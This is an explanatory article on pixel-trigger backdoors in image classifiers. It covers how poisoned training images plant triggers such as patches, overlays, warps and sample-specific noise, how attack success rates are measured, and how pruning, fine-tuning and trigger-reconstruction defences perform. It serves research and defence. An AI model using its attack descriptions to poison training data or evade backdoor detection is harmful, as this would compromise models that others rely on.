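# Pixel-Trigger Backdoors in Image Models: What Attack Success Rates Show After Detection and Removal

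## How pixel-trigger backdoors are built and how their success is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "stop sign" or the name of an employee. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier during training and activates with a certain mark in the picture, called the trigger. The classifier still labels ordinary pictures as its owner expects, but it gives a triggered picture a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class, whatever the picture shows. A pixel trigger is a change to the image's pixel values, such as a small patch in a corner, a faint second picture laid over the first, a slight warp, or noise too weak for a person to notice.

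Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs marked with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

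Attacks and defences have multiplied. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and tested them against each other in 11,492 evaluations. Researchers judge the results mainly by the attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. ASR depends on how the attacker built the trigger and which images are counted, so interpreting a result requires knowing both.

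### How a few altered images plant a second rule

Inside, a classifier is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The image enters as a grid of pixel values and a probability for each class comes out. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Training sets the weights. The training program takes an image with its label, measures the error with a loss function (a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Gu and colleagues write the goal as

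Θ* = arg min Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where F_Θ is the model with weights Θ, xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label and L the loss. The sum contains images and labels and nothing else. If some regularity in the pixels predicts the label, using it lowers the loss, and it makes no difference whether that regularity is the shape of a wing or a white square in the corner.

Suppose an attacker takes some pictures of trucks, ships and cats, puts a white square in the corner of each and changes their labels to "bird". The square now predicts the label "bird" in every altered picture, even though the contents suggest another label. Since ordinary pictures have no square, the model can learn to classify by content unless the square is present, with little conflict between the two rules. A few altered images can be enough because training responds most strongly to images whose labels the model still gets wrong,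 and the model keeps getting a truck labelled "bird" wrong until it learns to use the square. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and planted the backdoor with 75 altered images. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training images that carry the trigger, was 0.15%.

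Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks, one that classifies images and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker usually can't change the model's structure, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. When they looked for signs of this in their models, they found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in a classifier of handwritten digits. The traffic-sign model had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

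### Patches and overlays

A patch replaces a few pixels and leaves the others alone. Nguyen and Tran, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), write the BadNets construction with a mask:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern, x′ is the resulting image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the formula replaces the pixels inside the patch with the pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. In a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%. If the patch is pure white, a covered pixel with a value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale becomes 255.

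An overlay does the reverse, changing nearly every pixel by a little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced this construction, now known as Blended:

x′ = (1 − a)x + ap

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows through. With a = 0.2, a pixel of 100 under a trigger value of 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. At this setting, no pixel can change by more than 51 steps, a fifth of the scale. This is the patch formula with a mask that has the value a everywhere, but an overlay makes a modest change across the whole image, while a patch makes a large change in a tiny area.

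Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as their patterns. Later researchers kept using the cartoon, and the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, lists it with a = 0.2 as the standard trigger for Blended. The standard trigger for BadNets is a 3×3 white square in the lower right corner.

### Warps and triggers that differ from image to image

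*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves a picture's existing pixels instead of adding a patch or overlay. Its trigger is a fixed field of small, smooth displacements, which makes the photograph look as if seen through slightly uneven glass. For each position in the new image, the field specifies where in the original to take the colour from. Human inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the pictures in the WaNet test, against 7.4% for patches and 5.7% for overlays. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 94.15% of ordinary images correctly and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the target class. Early versions had learned pixel-level artefacts of the processing rather than the warp, so Nguyen and Tran also trained the model on correctly labelled images with other, random distortions. It then classified 93.55% of randomly distorted images correctly, so warping in general does not activate this backdoor, and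 testers need the trigger warp to measure its success.

SSBA, the attack that Li, Li and colleagues (2020) describe in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses a different trigger for each image. A separate network, of a kind developed for hiding messages in pictures, writes the same short text string into every image as faint noise that varies with the image. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection and 100% on photographs of 100 people's faces. When Li and colleagues gave each test image the noise made for a different image, the ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces, perhaps, they suggest, because faces resemble each other so much. Making a separate trigger for each image therefore doesn't guarantee that the trigger works only on that image, which has to be measured separately.

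In the Input-Aware attack, Nguyen and Tran trained the model so that a trigger made for one image would not work on another. A generator network, trained together with the classifier, produces a pattern for each image. Some training images carry another image's pattern and keep their correct label. On CIFAR-10, images with their own pattern were classified as the target class 99.32% of the time. The model correctly classified 88.16% of images with a mismatched pattern, compared with 94.65% of images with no pattern. This gap of 6.5 points could come from the backdoor sometimes firing on the wrong pattern or from the pattern covering up pixels, and the cause can't be determined from accuracy alone.

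*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger types in image classification, found that SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers are subtler, need higher poisoning rates than BadNets. At the highest rate tested, SSBA reached an ASR of at most 90% and WaNet at most 59%. At a rate of 0.5%, the maximums were 50% and 12%. These results are well below the near-perfect ASRs in the original papers. This may be partly because the *SoK* experiments adapted pretrained models, whereas Nguyen and Tran controlled the whole training run of WaNet.

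### Poisoning with correct labels

All five constructions, in their usual form, change the labels of the poisoned images to the target class. This is called dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who inspects the training set can see the false labels, such as a truck labeled as a bird. Turner and colleagues showed that searching for these images takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how poorly each fitted its label. Of the 100 images that carried the trigger and a false label, about 20 were among the 300 that fitted worst.

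Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping every label correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats dirty-label and clean-label attacks as the two broad families in the literature. In the clean-label version that Turner and colleagues studied, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. Just adding a trigger to these images hardly works. A model can easily classify a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so it has little need to learn a square in the corner. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, only one of the ten possible target classes passed 50% ASR. They then made the bird harder for a model to recognise, so that the trigger became the easier cue, but kept the alterations small enough that the label still looked right to a person. With 75 such images, the ASR exceeded 50%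 for half of the classes. Throughout training, the model's loss on these images stayed high when the trigger was removed, which gives some direct support to their explanation that the model relied on the trigger and had not learned the rest of the picture. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that may change labels, and still reach a lower ASR.

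### Who could plant a backdoor

A data supplier can plant a backdoor without access to the model. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a company's data-collection team who knows neither the model's design nor the other training images. They added 57 pictures of faces with a certain pair of sunglasses to a collection of around 600,000, and the model then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. A supplier can also pass on poisoned pictures unintentionally, since a company that gathers pictures from the internet accepts files from anyone.

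A model supplier has more freedom because it can alter the training data, the training settings or the weights themselves. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, or who downloads a finished one and adapts it. Her main protection is to test the model on her own images and reject it if the accuracy is too low, but a backdoored model passes this test because her images contain no trigger. Adapting the model may not help much either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A clean model retrained the same way correctly classified 72.7% of ordinary signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger.

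Wu and colleagues sort attacks the same way, by whether the attacker needs to control only the data or the training run as well. BadNets falls in the data-only group, although Gu and colleagues presented it as a danger from model suppliers.

| Construction | What the trigger does to the image | Same trigger on every image? | Labels of poisoned images | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
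| BadNets | Replaces a small patch | Yes | Changed | Data |
| Blended | Mixes in a faint picture | Yes | Changed | Data |
| SSBA | Adds faint noise that carries a string | No | Changed | Data |
| WaNet | Shifts pixels by a fixed warp | Same warp, different pixel changes | Changed | Data and training |
| Input-Aware | Adds a pattern from a generator network | No | Changed | Data and training |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | Adds a patch, on training images that are also made hard to classify | Yes | Correct | Data |

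### Counting successes

Three rates describe a backdoored model, before or after someone has tried to repair it. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The ASR is the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the function T adds the trigger to test images whose true label y differs from the target class t. The ASR is the share of these images that the model f classifies as t. Recovered accuracy, the third rate, is the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly after a defence. Wu and colleagues call it "robust accuracy" and point out that, ideally, it should rise by as much as the ASR falls.

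The condition after the vertical bar is easy to omit. Li and colleagues, for instance, define the ASR as successfully attacked poison samples divided by all poison samples, which leaves unclear whether images of the target class are counted. If the backdoor's target is "bird", a triggered image of a bird that the model labels "bird" gives no evidence about whether the backdoor works.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten classes, with 1,000 in the target class, and the tester adds the trigger to the other 9,000. Before repair, the model assigns 8,400 of these to the target class, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,400 / 9,000 = 93.3%. After repair, it assigns only 180 to the target class, and the ASR is 180 / 9,000 = 2.0%. If the tester wrongly includes the target-class images and the repaired model labels 950 of them correctly, those 950 count as successes, and the ASR after repair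 becomes (180 + 950) / 10,000 = 11.3%. Adding the same 950 images to the count before repair raises the ASR only from 93.3% to 93.5%. The mistake therefore has little effect on the ASR while the attack works, but accounts for most of it once the attack mostly fails. Even a repair that eliminated every real success would score 9.5%. With 200 classes of equal size, the target class would make up only 0.5% of the test set, and the mistake would do little harm.

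Recovered accuracy is the share of the 9,000 triggered images that get their true label after the repair. With an ASR of 2.0%, 8,820 images avoid the attacker's target class. If 8,100 of them are labeled correctly, recovered accuracy is 90.0%, and the remaining 720 are assigned to other wrong classes. Another repair could reach the same ASR with a recovered accuracy of only 50%. The attacker could then no longer choose the label but could still cause errors, which is a serious problem for a traffic-sign detector.

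An ASR also applies only to a particular trigger at a particular strength. Chen and colleagues found that it rose steadily as they made the overlay stronger at test time, and noted that an attacker can train with a faint pattern and later use a bold one. Turner and colleagues found a sharper increase with patches. For every class in which the faint training trigger achieved an ASR of more than 20%, the fully visible trigger raised it to nearly 100% in the same model. The ASR also depends on the confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues accepted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which can only lower the number of successes compared with accepting the top answer at any probability.

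### Why zero is the wrong baseline

A clean model also misclassifies some images as the target class. If a clean ten-class model gets 6% of images wrong and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.67% of images from other classes to any given target, or 60 out of 9,000. The 180 successes left after repair in the example are about 120 more than ordinary errors would produce. With 9,000 images, the sampling error on a rate of 2.0% is only about 0.15 percentage points, so this excess is unlikely to be due to chance. If the clean model's own rate were 2.0%, this measure would not distinguish the repaired model from it. Reducing the ASR to zero would then be no further evidence that the backdoor was gone, and might mean that the repair had trained the model to avoid the target class.

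A model's ordinary errors are not spread evenly across classes, and the trigger itself can cause some of them by hiding part of the picture. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, a clean detector, with no backdoor, had an average accuracy of 90.0% on ordinary signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. On speed-limit signs, its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. The baseline for attack success must therefore come from a clean model tested on the same triggered images, with its design and training data matched as closely as possible to those of the backdoored model. Li and colleagues report such baselines for their clean models, 0.0% on the 200-class ImageNet subset and 0.1% on the face images. With that many classes, an error seldom lands on the target class, so zero is a fair approximation. It is less accurate with ten classes and could be badly misleading with three,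 as in the traffic-sign data. Chen and colleagues used a different control, the share of images with a wrong pattern that the model assigns to the target class, which helps to separate a response to the trigger from a response to any disturbance.

Even when the ASR is at the clean baseline, the backdoor may remain, because the ASR measures the model's response only to the trigger the tester used.

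A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned images and remove them, or train in a way that keeps the model from learning the trigger. A defender who has only the finished model can test it for a backdoor and change its weights to remove one. Once the model is in use, the defender can reject an incoming image as suspicious, or clean it before the model classifies it.

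## Pruning and fine-tuning: why training on clean images can leave the trigger working

A defender who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger, but she often has some clean images with labels she can trust. With only the model and those images, she can try two repairs that take little computation. Pruning deletes parts of the network that clean images barely activate. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images, starting from the attacker's weights. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried each repair alone and then one after the other on three backdoored models.

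### Neurons that stay quiet until the trigger appears

A neuron is a unit that adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. Under the common ReLU rule, it outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron at zero is dormant. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign model that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues later found the same in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser, and concluded that a backdoor uses capacity that the ordinary task leaves unused.

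To repair the model, the defender runs her clean images through it and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She deletes these neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average activation, and measures the accuracy on clean images after each deletion. She stops when the accuracy falls below a limit she set beforehand, then fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

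The first deletions had no effect, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next deletions removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the ASR collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, depending on the model. Pruning beyond that point began to reduce clean accuracy. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR, so she can use only clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

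The three attacks use different triggers. The face recogniser has the sunglasses backdoor of Chen and colleagues. In the speech recogniser, which isn't an image model, added noise makes the model report each spoken digit as the next one up. In the traffic-sign detector, a Post-it note makes the model misclassify the sign, but not as any particular class.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, pruning alone | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
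|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The best result is for faces, with an ASR of 0% and no loss of accuracy. *Fine-Pruning* reports in its abstract that reaching 0% lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, but its detailed results show a loss of at most 0.2 points for any model.

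The 28.8% for traffic signs is calculated differently from the other two figures. Because this attacker has no target class, Liu and colleagues define the ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs). With a clean accuracy of 87.3%, an ASR of 28.8% means that the repaired detector classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with under 1% before the repair. The formula also counts errors that the note causes by covering part of the sign. Those errors alone would give the clean detector of Gu and colleagues an ASR of about 9%. The backdoor therefore probably accounts for most, but not all, of the remaining 28.8%.

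Liu and colleagues argue that neither fine-tuning nor pruning is enough alone. Fine-tuning left the traffic-sign attack almost intact and the speech attack more than half as effective as before. Pruning worked better but lowered accuracy by up to 4%, and an attacker who expects it can train the model so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. When they pruned a face recogniser trained this way, the ASR began to fall only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. Reducing the ASR of the adapted speech attack to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of the adapted attacks to 0% for faces and speech and 36.6% for traffic signs.

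### Why clean images barely move the weights

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Liu and colleagues argue that neurons used only by the backdoor receive almost no gradient from clean images. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights wᵢ, inputs xᵢ and bias b,

h = max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂h) · xᵢ if the sum is positive, and 0 if it is negative

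The gradient of each outgoing weight is proportional to h, so it is also zero when the neuron is dormant. If no clean image activates the neuron, fine-tuning leaves its weights as the attacker set them.

Two results in the same paper fit this account badly. The face recogniser had clearly visible trigger-only neurons, yet fine-tuning alone reduced its ASR from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning should also be able to change a backdoor that an attacker has moved onto neurons that clean inputs also use, but the adapted speech attack still had an ASR of 52.0% afterwards. Dormant neurons may be part of the explanation, but something else must also affect whether fine-tuning works.

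The trigger may also survive because the model already classifies the clean images well, so they produce little error to learn from. This explanation applies wherever the backdoor sits in the network. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class, the gradient with respect to that class's score is p − 1. The gradient is −0.9 at p = 0.1 but only −0.01 at p = 0.99, ninety times smaller, and every weight in the network receives a correspondingly weaker signal.

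In 2023, Zhu, Wei and colleagues looked for this effect inside a model in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They planted a Blended backdoor, which uses a faint overlay as its trigger, in a CIFAR-10 classifier at a poisoning rate of 10%, then fine-tuned the classifier on 5% of the clean training images (2,500 pictures) for 100 epochs, or passes over those pictures. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy from 93.44% to 92.48%. They also compared the weight norm, the overall size of a neuron's weights, before and after fine-tuning for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and found that most norms had hardly changed.

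They also measured how strongly each neuron was tied to the backdoor by comparing its activation on clean images with its activation on the same images with the trigger added. Only someone who has the trigger can do this. During fine-tuning, the gradients were very small for all the neurons, with no clear difference between those tied to the backdoor and the rest. This favours the second explanation, because dormant backdoor neurons would have had smaller gradients than the other neurons.

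The norms are limited evidence that a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues plotted them for ten attacks, and fine-tuning changed them little in every case. Yet for two of those attacks, the BadNets patch and the WaNet warp, fine-tuning cut the ASR to 1.70% and 1.26% in the main experiments. A backdoor can evidently disappear while the norms barely change. A norm measures only the overall size of a neuron's weights, and fine-tuning can alter their proportions without altering that size.

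Zhu and colleagues also ran the pruning step of fine-pruning by itself on this newer type of network. It lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 points and still left an ASR above 97% for seven of eight attacks, so these backdoors were not in the least active neurons. Fine-tuning the pruned model then reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 8.32%, a tenth of what fine-tuning left without pruning, possibly because the pruned model made many more mistakes on clean images, which gave fine-tuning a stronger gradient. But against a clean-label attack, fine-pruning left an ASR of 78.72%, compared with 10.76% for fine-tuning alone.

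### Forcing the weights to move

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues, FT-SAM, takes the shortage of gradient as the problem to solve. It combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even when someone disturbs them slightly:

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

w stands for the weights, ε for the disturbance and ρ for the limit on its size. T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so large weights may move further than small ones.

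Each FT-SAM training step first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on a batch of clean images, then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. Because the shifted model makes more errors, this gradient is much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning. Each weight's shift is proportional to its gradient times the square of its value, so a weight of 0.5 shifts 25 times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because, in the backdoored models they examined, neurons tied to the backdoor tended to have large norms. After FT-SAM, the norms of those neurons had shrunk the most.

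With the same 2,500 images, FT-SAM reduced the ASR of Blended to 4.91% at a clean accuracy of 92.44%. Its average ASR over the ten attacks was 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the average ASR was 1.16%, but accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%. Zhu and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that influenced the repaired models. For a picture of a deer with nine different triggers, the maps centre on the deer's head. They conclude that the repair has eliminated the backdoor, but one picture tested with the original triggers is weak evidence for that.

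### Finding the sensitive neurons

In 2021, two years before FT-SAM, Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* described disturbing a model's neurons to decide which to delete. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ, within a limit, to maximize the error on clean images. Backdoored models failed under smaller disturbances than a clean one did. They assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, although no image carried a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the disturbance activating backdoor neurons that clean images normally leave dormant.

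Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity as the criterion for deletion. It gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which scales the neuron's weights, and adjusts only these values:

min over m of [ α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance, and α sets the balance between them. A neuron that causes errors when disturbed gets a low mask value. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2, without fine-tuning. The network in the main experiments has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small set of images is enough to fit the masks.

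With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 points. Against an overlay of random noise, it lowered the ASR to 0.46%. The ASR after ANP was much higher in later tests against Blended that used a different overlay and different settings. It was 57.38% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 84.90% in another comparison.

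Wu and Wang's tests on the noise overlay show how much the settings matter. They varied the limit on the disturbance and the number of steps used to compute it. With a limit of 0.4, one step gave an ASR of 0.46% and ten steps gave 31.34%. With a limit of 0.1, the order reversed, with 65.19% after one step and 0.90% after ten. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3% and was highest at the setting that left an ASR of 31.34%, so a defender who chose settings by clean accuracy would have picked that one. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders instead plant a known backdoor in a model of their own, tune the settings on that model, and reuse them.

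### Fine-tuning that raises the success rate

Fine-pruning uses fine-tuning to restore accuracy, and Liu and colleagues treated that step as harmless at worst. Zhu and colleagues found cases where fine-tuning raised the ASR. After ANP, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images raised the ASR of SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, from 16.18% to 35.46%. It raised the ASR of LF, which uses a smooth low-frequency pattern, from 26.38% to 63.33%. When they fine-tuned with FT-SAM instead, both ended at about 4%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always raise the ASR after ANP, and it lowered the ASR of Blended from 57.38% to 42.28%.

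Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, built a repair around this problem in 2024. Their two-stage defence, TSBD, starts by unlearning, which is training in reverse. The defender takes a copy of the model and changes its weights to increase the loss on clean images, until its accuracy is down to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. For each neuron she adds up how far its weights moved:

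NWC = Σ |θ(unlearned) − θ(backdoored)|

Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most in this process are largely the same ones that change most when a researcher makes the model unlearn triggered images, which the defender can't do because she has none. Ranking neurons by how much they change also identified backdoor neurons better than Liu and colleagues' criterion, low activation on clean images. The defender then returns to the original model, takes the 15% of neurons that changed most, and sets the 70% of their weights that changed most to zero.

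Across four attacks (BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA), this reset brought the ASR to 0.00%, but clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy to about 91% but raised the ASR to 1.69% for BadNets, 5.57% for LF, 6.39% for Blended and 7.6% for SSBA. Lin and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning bringing the backdoor back.

The backdoor returns only slightly, and for BadNets it may not return at all. If errors were spread evenly across the classes, a model that got 9% of images wrong would have an ASR of about 1% from those errors alone. At 18% wrong, the error rate after the reset, the ASR would be about 2%. The measured ASR at that point was 0.00%, which suggests that the reset had made the model avoid the target class. Some of the later rise would then be ordinary errors coming back. The 7.6% for SSBA is too high for that explanation and looks like a residual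 backdoor.

The second stage of TSBD replaces ordinary fine-tuning with a version that penalises large gradients:

L_ft = L + λ‖∇L‖

Lin and colleagues chose the penalty because neurons in backdoored models had larger gradients during unlearning than those in clean models. With the penalty, the four ASRs ended between 1.37% and 2.64%, at about the same accuracy. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced the average ASR from 97.29% to 2.18%. It worked less well when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, possibly because the backdoor neurons then stand out less during unlearning.

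FT-SAM and TSBD are similar in practice, even though FT-SAM produces larger gradients and TSBD penalises them. Lin and colleagues approximate TSBD's penalty by computing part of the gradient at weights shifted to increase the loss, which is also the central step of FT-SAM. The main difference is that TSBD wipes the suspicious weights before fine-tuning begins.

### How much fine-tuning would be enough

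Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about plain fine-tuning in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, even though the paper presents a new attack. Citing earlier work, they write that fine-tuning "trivially succeeds given sufficient epochs, since this converges to retraining". They fine-tuned for only five epochs, so they did not test this claim themselves.

The claim doesn't follow from the way training works, though it is plausible for a defender with a full set of clean training data. Fine-tuning and retraining minimise the same loss from different starting points, so they can end at different weights. Once the clean images produce almost no error, further epochs hardly change the weights. In 2018, Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might supply weights close to a solution that fits the clean data and still contains the backdoor. They proposed adding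 random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise erases the attacker's weights and makes the procedure equivalent to retraining, but they left open how much noise that takes.

Zhu and colleagues give an idea of the price in data. They fine-tuned for 100 epochs on 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with these ASRs:

| Attack | No repair | 500 images | 2,500 images | 5,000 images |
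|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 6.14% | 1.70% | 1.17% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 9.79% | 1.26% | 1.50% |
| Input-Aware | 98.35% | 69.51% | 65.85% | 10.44% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 94.87% | 90.04% | 65.32% |
| LF | 99.06% | 98.87% | 93.89% | 69.22% |
| Blended | 97.71% | 87.98% | 82.22% | 77.20% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 99.70% | 35.50% | 99.61% |

Blended still succeeded more than 75% of the time after 100 epochs on 5,000 images, which is as much training as ten epochs on the whole collection. More images helped against most of the triggers, but part of the gain may come from the extra training. At 256 images per update, 100 epochs give about 2,000 updates with 5,000 images and about 200 with 500. Trojan, which optimises its trigger pattern on a model, didn't follow this trend. Its ASR dropped to 35.50% with 2,500 images but was back near 100% with 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea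 that fine-tuning on more images steadily approaches the effect of retraining.

Raising the learning rate (the size of each step) also moves the weights further, but it lowers accuracy. Wu and Wang fine-tuned on 500 images for 2,000 updates of 128 images each, or 512 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise overlay still had an ASR of 47.17%. At 0.02, its ASR fell to 10.20%, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.82% to 88.98%, and the average drop across six attacks was 7.04 points. Wu and Wang suspect that large steps destroy features the model had learned from 45,000 images, and that 500 images are too few to learn good replacements.

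A defender with the whole training set, clean and labelled, could avoid that loss, but she could then also train a new model from scratch and wouldn't need the attacker's weights. The advantage of fine-tuning is speed. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning AlexNet, the network in the speech experiment, takes under an hour, while training it from scratch takes more than six days.

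## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger, and what weak or spread-out triggers do to the test

Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor in place. A defender who had the trigger could add it to her images and train the model to ignore it, but the attacker keeps it secret. In trigger reconstruction, the defender tries to work out the trigger from the model by searching for one pattern of pixels that makes the model assign images of every kind to the same class. If an unusually small pattern does this, it is evidence of a backdoor and an estimate of the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test, which later papers on attacks often use to show that their attacks can evade detection.

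### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse compares the classes of a model with each other. Changing pictures of trucks, ships and cats into "bird" with one fixed alteration normally takes a large alteration, because it has to outweigh whatever each picture shows. If the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its target, the attacker's trigger already does this, so the smallest alteration that works can't be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues write this as

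δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ min over i ≠ t of δ(all → i)

where δ(all → t) is the size of the smallest alteration that moves images of all classes to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image. The second is an assumption about the attacker, who supposedly keeps the trigger small so that nobody notices it.

The defender needs the model and some clean images. Since she doesn't know the target class, she treats every class in turn as a suspect. For each one she looks for a mask m and a pattern p, combined with the image x in the same way as in a BadNets patch:

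min over m, p of [ Σ ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mp)) + λ|m| ]

The first term is the loss of the model f when the label of every altered image is t, so it is small when the model classifies the altered images as t. |m| is the sum of the mask values, so a fully covered pixel adds 1 and a half-covered pixel adds 0.5. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the mask and the pattern. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

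The search produces one reconstructed trigger per class. For a model that recognises the faces of 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for every class, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes for comparison.

### Flagging the odd class out

Every class has some smallest trigger, even in a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when one is too small. Neural Cleanse gives each class an anomaly index:

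A = |L − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

L is the mask size for the class, and the median is over all classes. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances |L − median|. A single extreme class hardly affects the median or the MAD, which is useful because a backdoor would produce such a class. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The defender flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

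Suppose the masks of a ten-class model have a median size of 60 pixels and a MAD of 8. The denominator is 1.4826 × 8 = 11.9. A class with a 20-pixel mask scores 40 / 11.9 = 3.4, and the defender flags it. A class with a 45-pixel mask scores 15 / 11.9 = 1.3 and passes, even if it is the attacker's target. The cut-off is about 36 pixels. A class with a 100-pixel mask also scores 3.4, but this doesn't indicate a backdoor, because a large mask means the class is unusually hard to reach.

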